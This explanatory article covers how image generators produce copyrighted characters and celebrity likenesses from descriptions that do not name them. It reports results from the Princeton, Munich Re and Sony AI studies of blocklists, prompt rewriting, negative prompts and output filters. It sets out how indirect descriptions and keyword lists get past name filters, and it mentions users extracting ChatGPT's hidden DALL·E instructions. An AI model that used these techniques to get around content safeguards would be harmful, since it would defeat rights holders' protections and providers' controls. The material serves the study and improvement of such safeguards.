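# Generating Protected Characters and Real People's Likenesses from Descriptions That Do Not Name Them

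## How an image generator can draw a character nobody named

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written request, or prompt. OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and many other companies offer such models to the public, and video generators work from prompts in much the same way. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures, many from the public internet, where film stills, game art and press photographs are common, so the models can produce recognisable pictures of Batman, Pikachu or a living actor. Film studios have gone to court over such pictures, and the large commercial providers now refuse or alter at least some requests for them.

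The simplest way to refuse is with a name blocklist, which rejects any prompt containing a forbidden name such as "Mario". But *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the words "videogame, plumber" alone consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. Neither word is a name, and no sensible blocklist would include either.

A direct prompt names the character or person, while an indirect prompt describes their traits without using the name or any known alias. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, which tested fourteen generators for Sony AI, Sony's research arm. All fourteen produced recognisable characters, celebrities or logos.

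### From a caption to a picture

Training begins with pictures that have captions. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) used about 800 million of them. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, wrote the captions, which average 109 words. A text encoder turns each caption into vectors (lists of numbers), and texts with related meanings tend to get similar numbers. A separate network compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers called a latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this compression because training on raw pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time.

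The training program then adds random noise to the latent, a little in some examples and a great deal in others, and a denoising network has to estimate what noise went in. For Stable Diffusion, the open model that *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes, training pushes down the average value of

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $y$ is the caption, $c(y)$ is the encoded caption, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Since the network receives the encoded caption together with the noisy latent, it can lower its error by using anything in the caption that helps to predict how the picture looks. If the caption mentions a red cap, an estimate that assumes red above a face will usually have a lower error than one that doesn't. Many newer generators, including Lens,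 train on a related objective called flow matching, in which the network learns a direction from noise towards the picture, but they use the caption in the same way.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, encodes the user's prompt, and removes some of the estimated noise, over and over. Lens takes 20 steps by default. In Stable Diffusion, layers known as cross-attention let each region of the picture draw on the words that bear on it. Most such systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence. At every step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, written $\varnothing$, and the program moves beyond the first in the direction away from the second:

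$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y)) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

He et al. set the strength $w$ to 3 for three of the models they tested. Any value above 1 makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less. This probably matters here because it favours the most typical picture for a set of words over less typical ones. After the last step, a decoder turns the cleaned latent into pixels.

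The generator never looks up a name during this sequence. It turns "Mario" into vectors just as it does "plumber", and the name has an effect only because training tied those vectors to certain pictures. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) calls diffusion, the noise-removal method described above, the dominant one, and describes a rival family of models that predict a picture piece by piece, roughly as a chatbot predicts words. Those models also learn which text goes with which pictures, so the same explanation applies to them.

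### Why traits lead to the same picture

Most captions containing the word "plumber" presumably belong to photographs of people with wrenches, and "videogame" alone covers thousands of games. Far fewer captions contain both words, and Mario dominates those because he is very nearly the only famous plumber in videogames. A model that has learned which pictures are likely given a caption will therefore draw Mario when prompted with both words, although neither is specific to him. This mismatch between a general prompt and a specific picture is central to the paper by He and colleagues.

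They also looked for evidence that captions are the cause. For each character, they had the language model GPT-4 propose fifty keywords and ranked them by how many texts in a collection contained both the keyword and the character's name. Keywords ranked on the captions of LAION, a huge open collection of web pictures, were mostly better at triggering characters than keywords ranked on collections of plain text. This is consistent with generators learning these links from captions, but doesn't prove it, because the experiment varied the prompts and not the training data. A second ranking measured how close the vector encoding of a description was to that of the character's name. The closer the two were, the more often the description produced the character. So the text encoder also contributes, since it can place a description that omits the name near the name before image generation starts.

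LAION's captions are the text that accompanied each picture on the web, and developers have since moved to captions written by AI models. There is little reason to think this change weakens the link between traits and characters. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes captions built from separate fields, which the developers sample and combine in training. One field is reserved for named characters, brands, landmarks and artworks. *Z-Image* (2025) describes captions that name public figures, and the longer captions are very detailed. Both practices pair a name with a detailed description of someone's appearance. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) includes an instruction for captioning anime pictures that can instead leave the name out. It requires the captioning model to describe a figure only by visible attributes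 when the picture's tags confirm no character. If the tags miss a famous character, that character's picture enters the training set with a description that omits the name, which amounts to an indirect prompt.

The encoders have changed too. Stable Diffusion used the text half of CLIP, a fairly small model that matches pictures with captions. Lens uses a language model with 20 billion parameters, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses one that handles both text and pictures (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*). *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) treats this shift to language models as a general trend. A language model is trained on a great deal of information about Mario that no caption contains, so it should connect him with a wider range of descriptions. Lens also has a "reasoner", a language model that expands vague requests into detailed prompts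 before the generator receives them. If a user asks for a videogame plumber, the reasoner could in principle add a moustache and a red cap to the prompt.

### Names, near-names and descriptions

Several kinds of prompt avoid a character's exact name without being indirect prompts, and experiments suggest that generators respond to them differently.

One way to avoid a character's exact name is to misspell it. When He and colleagues changed a single letter in each name, the open model Playground v2.5 drew only 8 of their 50 characters, and with three letters changed it drew one. Playground v2.5 is an older model, and a generator with a large language model as its encoder would probably handle misspellings better. Someone who misspells a name is still trying to name the character, and software that tolerates small spelling differences can match the misspelling to a list of names.

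A nickname such as "the Caped Crusader" for Batman is a second name, so a provider can add it to the blocklist. Hoag and colleagues had language models list aliases for each character or celebrity and had other language models check them. They discarded any prompt meant to be indirect if it contained a name or alias.

A title can evoke a picture that its words do not describe. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, gave five generators the bare titles of 767 well-known paintings, albums, films and series, excluding titles that contain proper names. "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produced the prism and rainbow of the Pink Floyd album cover, with no moon. They then either swapped one word of the title for a near-synonym, so that "The Scream" became "The Shriek", or replaced the title with a literal description of the picture. Both changes made the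 famous image less likely to appear, but the description generally had a smaller effect than the synonym. Distinctive wording also mattered. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, titles that resemble many other captions, such as "The Kiss", almost never evoked the famous image.

A title, like a name, is a label that works when it is distinctive, and small changes can break it. A description relies on many words, so losing one may not matter much. Descriptions are also harder to blocklist, because a character has a limited number of labels but can be described in countless ways. Some prompts combine a title with a description. "The captain from One Piece" leaves out the name of Luffy, the hero of that manga series, but it includes a title that a blocklist could contain, so it is an easier test of a name filter than a prompt that only describes his traits. Hoag and colleagues' instructions for writing indirect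 prompts ruled out names and aliases but did not mention franchise titles.

None of this shows what the user wanted. Hoag and colleagues distinguish adversarial generation, where someone tries to obtain protected material, from inadvertent generation, where a request for an ordinary picture produces a famous character. Inadvertent generation happens easily. In Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, an early test of commercial generators, neutral prompts such as "animated toys" and "outer space bounty hunter" returned figures plainly taken from existing films. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, a concept artist, had just reported the same thing in Midjourney and Microsoft's image generator. Someone evading a filter and someone illustrating a birthday card can type the same words. A safeguard that depends on detecting bad intent will miss the second person,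 who may publish the picture without knowing that it contains someone else's character.

### What the law protects

Copyright protects original expression, such as a drawing or a film. In the United States it can also protect a character separately from the works it appears in. *The Character Without an Author* (Vallens, 2026) lists Rocky, Godzilla, E.T. and James Bond among the characters that courts have accepted as protectable. But in 2025 a federal appeals court denied this protection to "Eleanor", the Ford Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, partly because the car lacked the consistent, distinctive traits a character needs.

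Copyright does not protect a name by itself. The US Copyright Office considers names, titles and short phrases too slight to be works of authorship, though trademark law may stop others from using a name in ways that confuse buyers. A filter that blocks the word "Mario" therefore blocks something copyright does not cover, while a picture of Mario may infringe whether or not the prompt named him. One name can also cover both free and protected material. An example from He and colleagues is Mickey Mouse, whose *Steamboat Willie* version is out of US copyright although later designs are not, so a filter that blocks the words "Mickey Mouse" blocks both.

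Real people don't own copyright in their own faces. They may instead have a right of publicity, mainly under the laws of individual US states, which lets them control commercial use of their identity. Identity includes a person's name, so in this case the blocked word is at least part of what the law protects. It also includes their likeness, which a picture can use without the name.

In his 2023 article *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, gave an early account of why characters are harder to protect than single pictures, which he called the Snoopy problem. The usual reason for expecting that training will seldom lead to copying is that a model retains the features its training pictures share and loses the particulars. A model trained on thousands of different pictures of coffee cups learns the general look of a coffee cup, which nobody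 owns. But if the pictures are all of Snoopy, the model learns what Snoopy looks like, and copyright protects the character. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce a thing the more abstractly the law protects it.

A developer worried about one memorised photograph can search the training set for duplicates and delete them. Doing so does little for a character who appears in many different poses, sizes and styles. He et al. make the same point about methods designed to prevent near-exact copying.

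### Where a safeguard can act

A provider can intervene at four places, and the first is the wording of the prompt. A name blocklist operates here, as does any other rule triggered by a particular word or string. Such rules are token-level safeguards, named after tokens, the small units into which software divides text. They run quickly, need little computing power, and work against direct prompts, but an indirect prompt doesn't contain the words or strings that trigger them.

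The other places allow a concept-level safeguard, one that targets the character or person however the user words the request. A provider can examine the prompt's meaning, for instance by asking a language model whether the description resembles any copyrighted character. It can also use prompt rewriting, in which a language model replaces the user's prompt with a more generic one before the generator runs. Developers can leave pictures of a chosen character out of the training set, or alter a finished model so that it no longer produces that character, which researchers call concept erasure. They can also supply a negative prompt, text that replaces the empty prompt in the second formula above, so that each step moves away from whatever the text describes. Finally, a provider can run an output filter, which checks the finished picture before the user receives it. In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*,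 Sag (2026) argues for monitoring and filtering at this last stage. He thinks this would help AI companies keep their defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and could lead to licensing on the model of Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads to rights holders' works.

Providers disclose only some of their safeguards. According to Hoag and colleagues, Google describes celebrity safeguards on both the prompt and the generated image. OpenAI's safety document for its DALL·E 3 generator lists five measures and specifically mentions intellectual property in the description of only one, prompt rewriting.

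Token-level and concept-level methods overlap in practice. A provider can put traits on a blocklist, but a list that contained "plumber" would also reject ordinary requests for pictures of plumbers. A classifier meant to judge meaning may rely on a few telling words and so miss prompts that lack them. Rewriting can fail in a similar way. When He and colleagues ran the prompt "Mario" through a simulation of OpenAI's rewriting step, the new prompt omitted the name but asked for a man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

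## The Princeton study of fifty characters

The "videogame, plumber" example comes from a study that He and colleagues, half of them at Princeton University, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know how easily a generator draws a copyrighted character from a prompt that does not name it, and how well a provider can prevent this without changing the model.

The study tested generators from 2023 and 2024, so its numbers are out of date. Developers can no longer use one of those generators, DALL·E 3, which OpenAI removed from its API on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Sony AI later tested fourteen generators, and its results are more current. The Princeton study is still worth examining in detail because it measured the safeguards one at a time, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial product.

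### Counting recognisable characters

The fifty characters came from eighteen American and foreign studios and subsidiaries, and included Mickey Mouse, Batman, Pikachu and Cuphead. He and colleagues picked famous characters because a model is more likely to have seen them in training. The results are therefore probably close to a worst case, and we can learn little from them about minor characters.

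The study used five image models and one video model, VideoFusion. Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF were open, so the researchers could control every setting. The fifth image model was DALL·E 3, which OpenAI ran behind its own safeguards. Most of the analysis used Playground v2.5 because it produced the best pictures, and the figures below are for that model unless another is named.

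No formula can decide whether a picture infringes copyright, since courts judge substantial similarity case by case. The researchers asked a narrower question: would someone recognise the picture as the character? Their first measure, DETECT, counts the characters for which the answer is yes:

$$\mathrm{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C, I_C)$$

Here $I_C$ is the picture generated for character $C$, and $d$ is 1 if a judge finds that character in it and 0 otherwise. The highest possible score is 50. The researchers ran each safeguard three times and averaged the counts, which is why the results contain fractions.

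The judge was GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts pictures. To check it, six of the authors independently labelled 200 images, and GPT-4V matched their majority verdict on 82.5% of them. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance, was 0.65. The human labellers also disagreed about some pictures, and most pairs of them scored between 0.6 and 0.8. On another fifty characters, GPT-4V's accuracy was 80%.

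A judge that errs on about one picture in six is good enough to distinguish a count of 30 characters from a count of 14, but it is less reliable for distinguishing 4 from 2. An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the judge tends to count too many characters or too few.

DETECT has an obvious loophole. A generator that refuses every request, or returns random noise, scores a perfect zero. So the second measure, CONS, estimates whether users still get roughly what they asked for:

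$$\mathrm{CONS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{C} P(\text{Yes} \mid I_C, s(C))$$

For each character, $s(C)$ is a general trait that nobody owns, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The score is the probability a separate model assigns to "yes" when given the picture and the question "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" Prompts with the correct name scored about 0.75. Names with three letters changed at random almost never produced the character and scored about 0.33, so that is roughly the score for a picture that has little to do with the request.

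CONS is a lenient test. Someone who asked for a cartoon mouse should be satisfied with any cartoon mouse, but someone who wanted Mickey Mouse for a birthday card will not be.

### Names, descriptions and keywords

Given only the name, Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 characters (60%) recognisably. A description is unlikely to work for the rest, because the model could not draw them even when given their names.

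Descriptions of about sixty words, which GPT-4 wrote without using the names, produced about 48%, or 24 of the fifty characters, four-fifths as many as the names did. But 48% is probably the rate for well-chosen descriptions. The researchers had GPT-4 write a hundred descriptions per character and ranked them by how close their encoding was to the name's. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters according to the paper's main text and 26 according to its appendix, while the bottom-ranked ones produced 16. In a separate test, descriptions produced an average of 21. An ordinary description of a famous character therefore worked somewhere between a third and a half of the time.

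The researchers also tried bare lists of keywords, which they chose by the two rankings from the previous section: closeness to the name in the text encoder, and how often a word and the name appear in the same text. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is highest when the word's vector $a$ points in the same direction as the name's vector $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

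As a baseline, they also took the keywords that GPT-4 itself listed first.

The ranking based on LAION's captions generally gave the best keyword lists. In one set of runs, five keywords from it produced 19.67 characters on average, close to the 21 produced by full descriptions. Twenty keywords ranked by captions or by the encoder did better than descriptions. In another test, fifty curated keywords produced 29.67 characters, practically the same as the characters' names did.

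The caption ranking may have succeeded because generators learn these links from captions. It may also have succeeded because captions mostly describe what is visible, so the words that often accompany a name in captions are more visual than those that accompany it in news articles or forum posts. Visual words would help any image generator, whatever its training data. Separating the two explanations would require training a model on captions with those words removed and testing whether the words lost their effect.

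Adding irrelevant words such as "dancing" to a name generally left the count unchanged, but a single wrong letter cut it to 8 (see the previous section). The researchers used an open model with no filter, so the misspellings failed because the model did not connect them to the characters.

### Descriptions against DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named a character, citing its content policy. Some of the sixty-word descriptions got through and produced polished pictures of the characters. He and colleagues give examples but no success rate, so the result shows that OpenAI's safeguards had a gap but not how large it was.

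OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the company tried to keep out protected characters by "transforming and refusing certain text inputs" but could not anticipate every variation. Both measures act on text. For public figures, OpenAI also added an output filter that removed images of them after generation. It tested 500 prompts from its early trial that were especially likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 34% before generating an image, and the image side of the system, including the filter, blocked a further 29%. The document describes no comparable filter or test for characters.

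OpenAI had run into the same problem with violence and nudity. Its testers found that a user could ask for "red liquid" instead of "blood", and the company took this as evidence that prompt checks need other safeguards as well.

### How rewriting and negative prompts work

The researchers could not inspect OpenAI's system, so they built a copy of its prompt-rewriting step. Other people had already got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions it followed when preparing prompts for DALL·E 3. The researchers adapted these to stress copyright, limited the result to about sixty words, and gave them to GPT-4. They concede that the instructions may not be exactly what OpenAI used.

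The instructions forbid naming or describing a copyrighted character, even indirectly, and ask for a specific different character with another colour, hair style or defining feature. GPT-4 did not reliably comply. Its version of "Mario" left out the name, which the generator did not need, but included the traits listed in the previous section and mentioned that the man was of Italian descent and inspired by classic video games.

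A negative prompt leaves the user's words alone and acts during generation. With a negative prompt $n$ in place of the empty one, the previous section's formula for exaggerating a prompt's influence becomes:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_n + w\,(\varepsilon_y - \varepsilon_n)$$

Here $\varepsilon_y$ and $\varepsilon_n$ are the network's noise estimates with the user's prompt $y$ and with $n$, and $w$ is the strength. If the prompt describes Mario and the negative prompt is "Mario", the method is intended to produce a plumber who doesn't resemble Mario.

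Negative prompts take effect late. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced which part of the picture each word influenced over thirty steps in Stable Diffusion 2. The word "glasses" influenced the area of a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network makes a separate estimate for each prompt and combines them only by subtraction, so the negative prompt has nothing to cancel out until the unwanted content has begun to appear. Ban and colleagues found that removal failed if the cancellation came after the object had nearly formed. They studied objects and adjectives, and a character may behave differently because its identity depends on a combination of features across the whole figure.

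A second weakness follows directly from the formula. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, rearrange it to show how far the final estimate lies from the one for the negative prompt:

$$\lVert \hat{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon_n \rVert = w\,\lVert \varepsilon_y - \varepsilon_n \rVert$$

The closer the two prompts are in meaning to the model, the smaller the right-hand side becomes. If they coincide, the right-hand side is zero and the generator follows the estimate for the negative prompt, which describes what it should avoid. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. They propose starting from the empty prompt's estimate instead, so that a collapse produces a neutral picture.

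### What the safeguards achieved

He and colleagues tested eleven settings of the negative prompt, each with the plain name as the user's prompt and again with the rewritten version. These are the most informative ones, for Playground v2.5:

| Negative prompt | DETECT, name as prompt | CONS, name as prompt | DETECT, rewritten prompt | CONS, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 0.75 | 14.33 | 0.80 |
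| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 | 0.74 | 17.33 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.33 | 0.72 | 7.00 | 0.81 |
| Character's name | 23.67 | 0.76 | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| Character's name and ten keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone cut the count by about half, from 30.33 to 14.33. To see why it failed so often, the researchers looked for each character's five strongest caption keywords in the rewritten prompts. Prompts that still produced the character contained 0.667 of them on average, compared with 0.387 for prompts that did not. The researchers also wrote a hundred rewrites per character and ranked them by similarity to the name, as they had done with the descriptions. The most similar rewrites produced 20 characters, and the least similar produced 12.

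Both results support the explanation that rewriting fails when it keeps the character's identifying traits, but the five keywords account for only some of the failures. An average of 0.667 keywords per failed prompt means that at least a third of those prompts contained none of the five. These prompts must have identified the character through other words, or through a combination of details that were harmless individually. A provider that only deleted the five strongest keywords from its rewrites would still miss them.

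The negative prompt did less on its own. Even with the name and ten keywords in it, the model drew 20.67 characters, likely because of guidance collapse. When the user's prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the two estimates are identical, and the formula reduces to the plain estimate for "Mario". The drop from 30.33 to 23.67 in that row may reflect only the loss of the usual exaggeration, without any steering away from the character.

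This would also explain why the two safeguards worked so well together. If each had removed its usual share independently of the other, about ten characters would have remained, but the researchers counted 4.33. A rewritten prompt is no longer identical to the character's name, and negative prompting relies on a difference between the two.

CONS barely changed, and with rewriting it rose slightly, probably because a longer prompt states the general traits that CONS measures. The combination worked on the other open image models too. The count fell from 33 to 1.67 for Stable Diffusion XL, from 33.67 to 2 for DeepFloyd IF and from 24.67 to 4.67 for PixArt-α. It fell least for VideoFusion, from 28.33 to 11.33. The researchers could not try the combination on DALL·E 3, which did not accept negative prompts from users.

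### A retest with human judges

The reinsurance company Munich Re has an interest in knowing how often generators infringe. Three of its researchers, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, repeated part of the experiment with the same fifty characters and had people judge the pictures. They found these shares of recognisable characters:

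| Model | No safeguard | Rewriting | Negative prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 38% | 16% | 10% |
| PixArt-α | 66% | 32% | 44% | 10% |

The combination again worked best on every model, so the Princeton result is unlikely to have been a quirk of GPT-4V's judgement. The individual figures are harder to compare because Sarna and colleagues "rewrote" prompts by replacing the name with ten keywords, which made them indirect prompts. These still produced 38% of the characters on Stable Diffusion 3.

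Their negative prompt, just the name, did much better on the two Stable Diffusion models than it had in the Princeton study. They put the name inside a longer sentence in the user's prompt, so the prompt and the negative prompt were never identical, and they set the strength $w$ to 7.5, whereas He and colleagues used 3 for most models. Both choices should push the picture further from the character, according to the formula.

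For some characters on Stable Diffusion 3, the stronger push from the negative prompt left a blank image with only a background. Such an image would count as a success under DETECT. It would score poorly on CONS, but CONS is an average over fifty characters, so two blank images would lower it by only about 0.03. CONS can therefore stay steady even if the safeguard occasionally produces a blank image.

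Sarna and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to make the character original and legally distinct. When the prompt named the character, this cut the rate from 68% to 6% on Stable Diffusion 2 but only from 78% to 72% on Stable Diffusion 3. They suspect that larger models have memorised the characters more thoroughly.

### Knowing which character to avoid

Every negative prompt in the Princeton table contains the character's name or keywords for that character, except the phrase "copyrighted character" used by itself. Adding that phrase left the count at 30.33. With rewriting, the count was slightly higher when the phrase was added, though the difference is within the variation between runs. The system has to identify the character to avoid in order to get from 14 characters down to 4.

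Luxi He and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that some mechanism can identify the character from the prompt. This is trivial for a direct prompt, which contains the name. But the large fall from 30.33 to 4.33 started from direct prompts, which a name blocklist would also have caught, though the user would then have received a refusal instead of a picture.

For indirect prompts the evidence is in the paper's appendix, and it is weaker. There the researchers put the correct name in the negative prompt and used descriptions or keywords as the user's prompt:

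| User's prompt | DETECT, no negative prompt | DETECT, name as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 21.00 | 10.33 |
| Five caption keywords | 19.67 | 12.33 |
| Ten curated keywords | 14.00 | 7.00 |
| Twenty curated keywords | 28.00 | 20.67 |
| Fifty curated keywords | 29.67 | 16.00 |

Even when the target was known exactly, at least half of the characters that had appeared before still appeared. CONS again hardly changed. Rewriting the descriptions and adding keywords to the negative prompt would probably have lowered these counts, as they did for names, but this test used neither.

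The appendix also describes two ways to detect prompts that refer to a character. One uses a language model to check whether the description resembles any copyrighted character. The other compares the prompt's encoding with a database of character descriptions and flags the prompt if its cosine similarity with any of them exceeds 0.7. The researchers tried both on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. The language model caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. The database comparison caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%. He and colleagues conclude that such a detector is fairly easy to build.

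For full descriptions of famous characters, that seems right. If the language model missed characters at random, using it in place of perfect knowledge would raise the count for descriptions from 10.33 to only about 11. More capable language models should do better. But the researchers did not run a detector and a generator together, and the scores measure whether the detector noticed a character, not whether it named the right one. Someone also has to add each character to the database, as with a blocklist.

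Ordinary prompts would also describe protected characters far less often than the test prompts did. If one prompt in a hundred described a protected character, the language model would correctly flag about 94 in every 10,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 330. That many wrong flags would be intolerable if each led to a refusal. They matter less if a flag only adds a name to the negative prompt, because steering a picture of an ordinary dog away from Goofy should seldom spoil it.

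Short prompts are the harder case, and the test of the detectors covered only descriptions. "Cartoon mouse" fits Mickey Mouse, other famous mice, and any mouse an illustrator might invent. A user who types it may have no character in mind, which leaves no intention for a detector to find. The provider needs to predict which character its generator tends to draw for those words, and that depends more on the generator's training than on the prompt.

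The study's own judge, GPT-4V, avoids this difficulty. The researchers gave it finished pictures and asked whether they contained any copyrighted character, without naming one. When they named the character in the question, its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69%. GPT-4V took 3.8 seconds to check a picture, while Playground v2.5 took 5.1 seconds to make one. He and colleagues used this check only to score their results, but a provider could use it as an output filter without having to guess the character from the prompt.

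## Sony AI's test of fourteen models

Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI tested the safeguards that companies run, whereas the Princeton researchers mostly tested safeguards they had built themselves. In March 2026 the Sony AI team sent the same 1,809 prompts to fourteen image generators, recorded which prompts each generator refused, and used another AI model to check the resulting images for protected material. Their report, published in July, covers celebrities and company logos as well as characters. It also includes less famous subjects, which the Princeton study left out.

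Sony has a stake in the outcome. It owns film and game characters, including one of the test subjects, Aloy from the *Horizon* games. An earlier Sony AI paper, *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), listed Sony with Marvel and Nintendo among the companies whose characters generators imitate. Sony AI is also developing a tool to stop such imitation, according to Hypebeast's *Sony AI Unveils "Protective AI" to Block Ghibli-Style Copies*. These interests are a reason to look for choices that raise the counts, but not to dismiss the results, since Hoag and colleagues print their prompt templates and scoring instructions.

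Some of the products, including DALL·E 3 and Amazon's Nova Canvas, have already been discontinued. AWS's page *Nova Canvas* gives 30 September 2026 as that model's end-of-life date. A product ranking from March is therefore of limited use now, but the basic finding seems to still hold. In October 2026 VN.ai, a start-up that checks generators for copyright problems, reported on fifteen models, including Midjourney v8.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Every model produced a protected character at least once without being given the name, according to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про. That is a low threshold, and VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding problems.

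### What the researchers counted

The test had 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 43 comic, cartoon and manga characters, 39 logos, 38 superheroes and villains, and 35 video-game characters. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, proposed the subjects in separate lists for Western and Eastern countries and for more and less mainstream subjects. People then reviewed the lists.

Each subject had nine prompts, three direct and six indirect. One direct prompt gave only the name with a category and origin, such as "comic superhero/villain - DC Comics", and the other two added a description of up to sixty words. Two of the indirect prompts were lists of up to fifty keywords, two were descriptions of about thirty words, and two were descriptions of about sixty words. Llama wrote the descriptions and keywords.

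The researchers ran three open models on their own machines: Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma. The other eleven generators were proprietary products from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI. Each generator made two pictures per prompt unless it refused the first time.

An attempt could end in a refusal, in a picture with recognisable protected material, or in a picture without any. Hoag and colleagues report the first two outcomes as rates:

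$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals}}{\text{all attempts}} \qquad\qquad \text{occurrence rate} = \frac{\text{recognisable pictures}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Both rates have the same denominator, so a generator can achieve a low occurrence rate by refusing many prompts. The Princeton study used CONS to guard against this, but the Sony AI test has no equivalent. All of its prompts also concern protected subjects, so the results don't show how often a strict generator refuses to draw a superhero the user invented.

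### Names against descriptions

Averaged over the fourteen generators, direct prompts gave recognisable output about 50% of the time and indirect prompts 27–28%. The three kinds of indirect prompt did about equally well. The generators refused only 7–8% of indirect prompts, so more than nine in ten got through. Among those that did, the share with recognisable output was

$$\frac{27.5}{100 - 7.5} \approx 30\%$$

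The same calculation works for direct prompts. The generators refused 12% of all prompts on average, and a third of the prompts were direct, so they must have refused about 21% of the direct ones. About 63% of the direct prompts they did not refuse gave recognisable output.

Among prompts that reached the generator, descriptions were therefore about half as effective as names. In the Princeton study, ordinary descriptions were about 70% as effective (21 characters against 30). The difference is unsurprising, because the Sony AI prompts came from a much smaller language model than GPT-4 and included lesser-known characters and real people.

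Results differed widely between providers. The open models refused no prompts, and Stability AI's three products refused about 1%. Google's Imagen 4 refused 5% and had the highest occurrence rate, 49%. Six of the fourteen generators exceeded 40%.

Refusal rates also don't capture all of a provider's safeguards. DALL·E 3 refused 11% of prompts and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused 31%, yet DALL·E 3 had a slightly lower occurrence rate, at 18%. The likely reason is that OpenAI rewrites prompts. A rewritten prompt still returns a picture, so rewriting lowers the occurrence rate without raising the refusal rate. DALL·E 3 would show the same pattern if, as an older model, it drew some subjects poorly, and the two rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

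### The three strictest generators

Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image each refused about 80% of direct prompts. Hoag and colleagues put this at two to five times the same generators' refusal rates for indirect prompts. Their appendix also gives rates by category, and weighting those by the number of subjects in each category produces the figures for long descriptions below:

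| Generator | Direct prompts refused | Long descriptions refused | Long descriptions with recognisable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 | about 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Nova Canvas | about 80% | 18% | 11% |
| Gen-4 Image | about 80% | 7% | 21% |
| Average of all fourteen | about 21% | 8% | 28% |

By this calculation, the gap for Runway's Gen-4 Image is about eleven times, wider than the paper's range. The model refused nearly every superhero named in the prompt, but produced recognisable output for 43% of long superhero descriptions, a little below the 48% average for all fourteen models.

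The refusals of direct prompts match what a name blocklist would produce. These three generators let most named logos through but refused almost every direct prompt in the other four categories. Because logos make up 19% of the subjects, the overall refusal rate was about 80%. Adding a sixty-word description to the name made no difference, although burying a forbidden request in extra detail, which researchers call dilution, had worked against an early Stable Diffusion filter.

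An output filter alone would probably not refuse so consistently. Generators often fail to draw a character even when given the name, as Playground v2.5 did in the Princeton study, and a filter that checked only finished pictures would not block those failed attempts. Something in these products was therefore almost certainly reacting to the prompt.

But a name blocklist cannot explain the refused descriptions, because they contain no names. Titan's refusals are the clearest evidence of another safeguard. Its refusal rate rose from 29% for thirty-word descriptions to 42% for sixty-word ones, and from 18% to 39% for celebrities. Extra detail gives a prompt classifier more to detect. It also helps the generator draw a better likeness, which an output filter could then catch.

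For celebrities, a check on the prompt better explains the refusals. No generator in the test produced a recognisable celebrity for more than 20% of long descriptions, so a filter that accurately recognised faces would have been unlikely to refuse 39%. The kind of request, or realistic pictures of people in general, probably triggered Titan's refusals.

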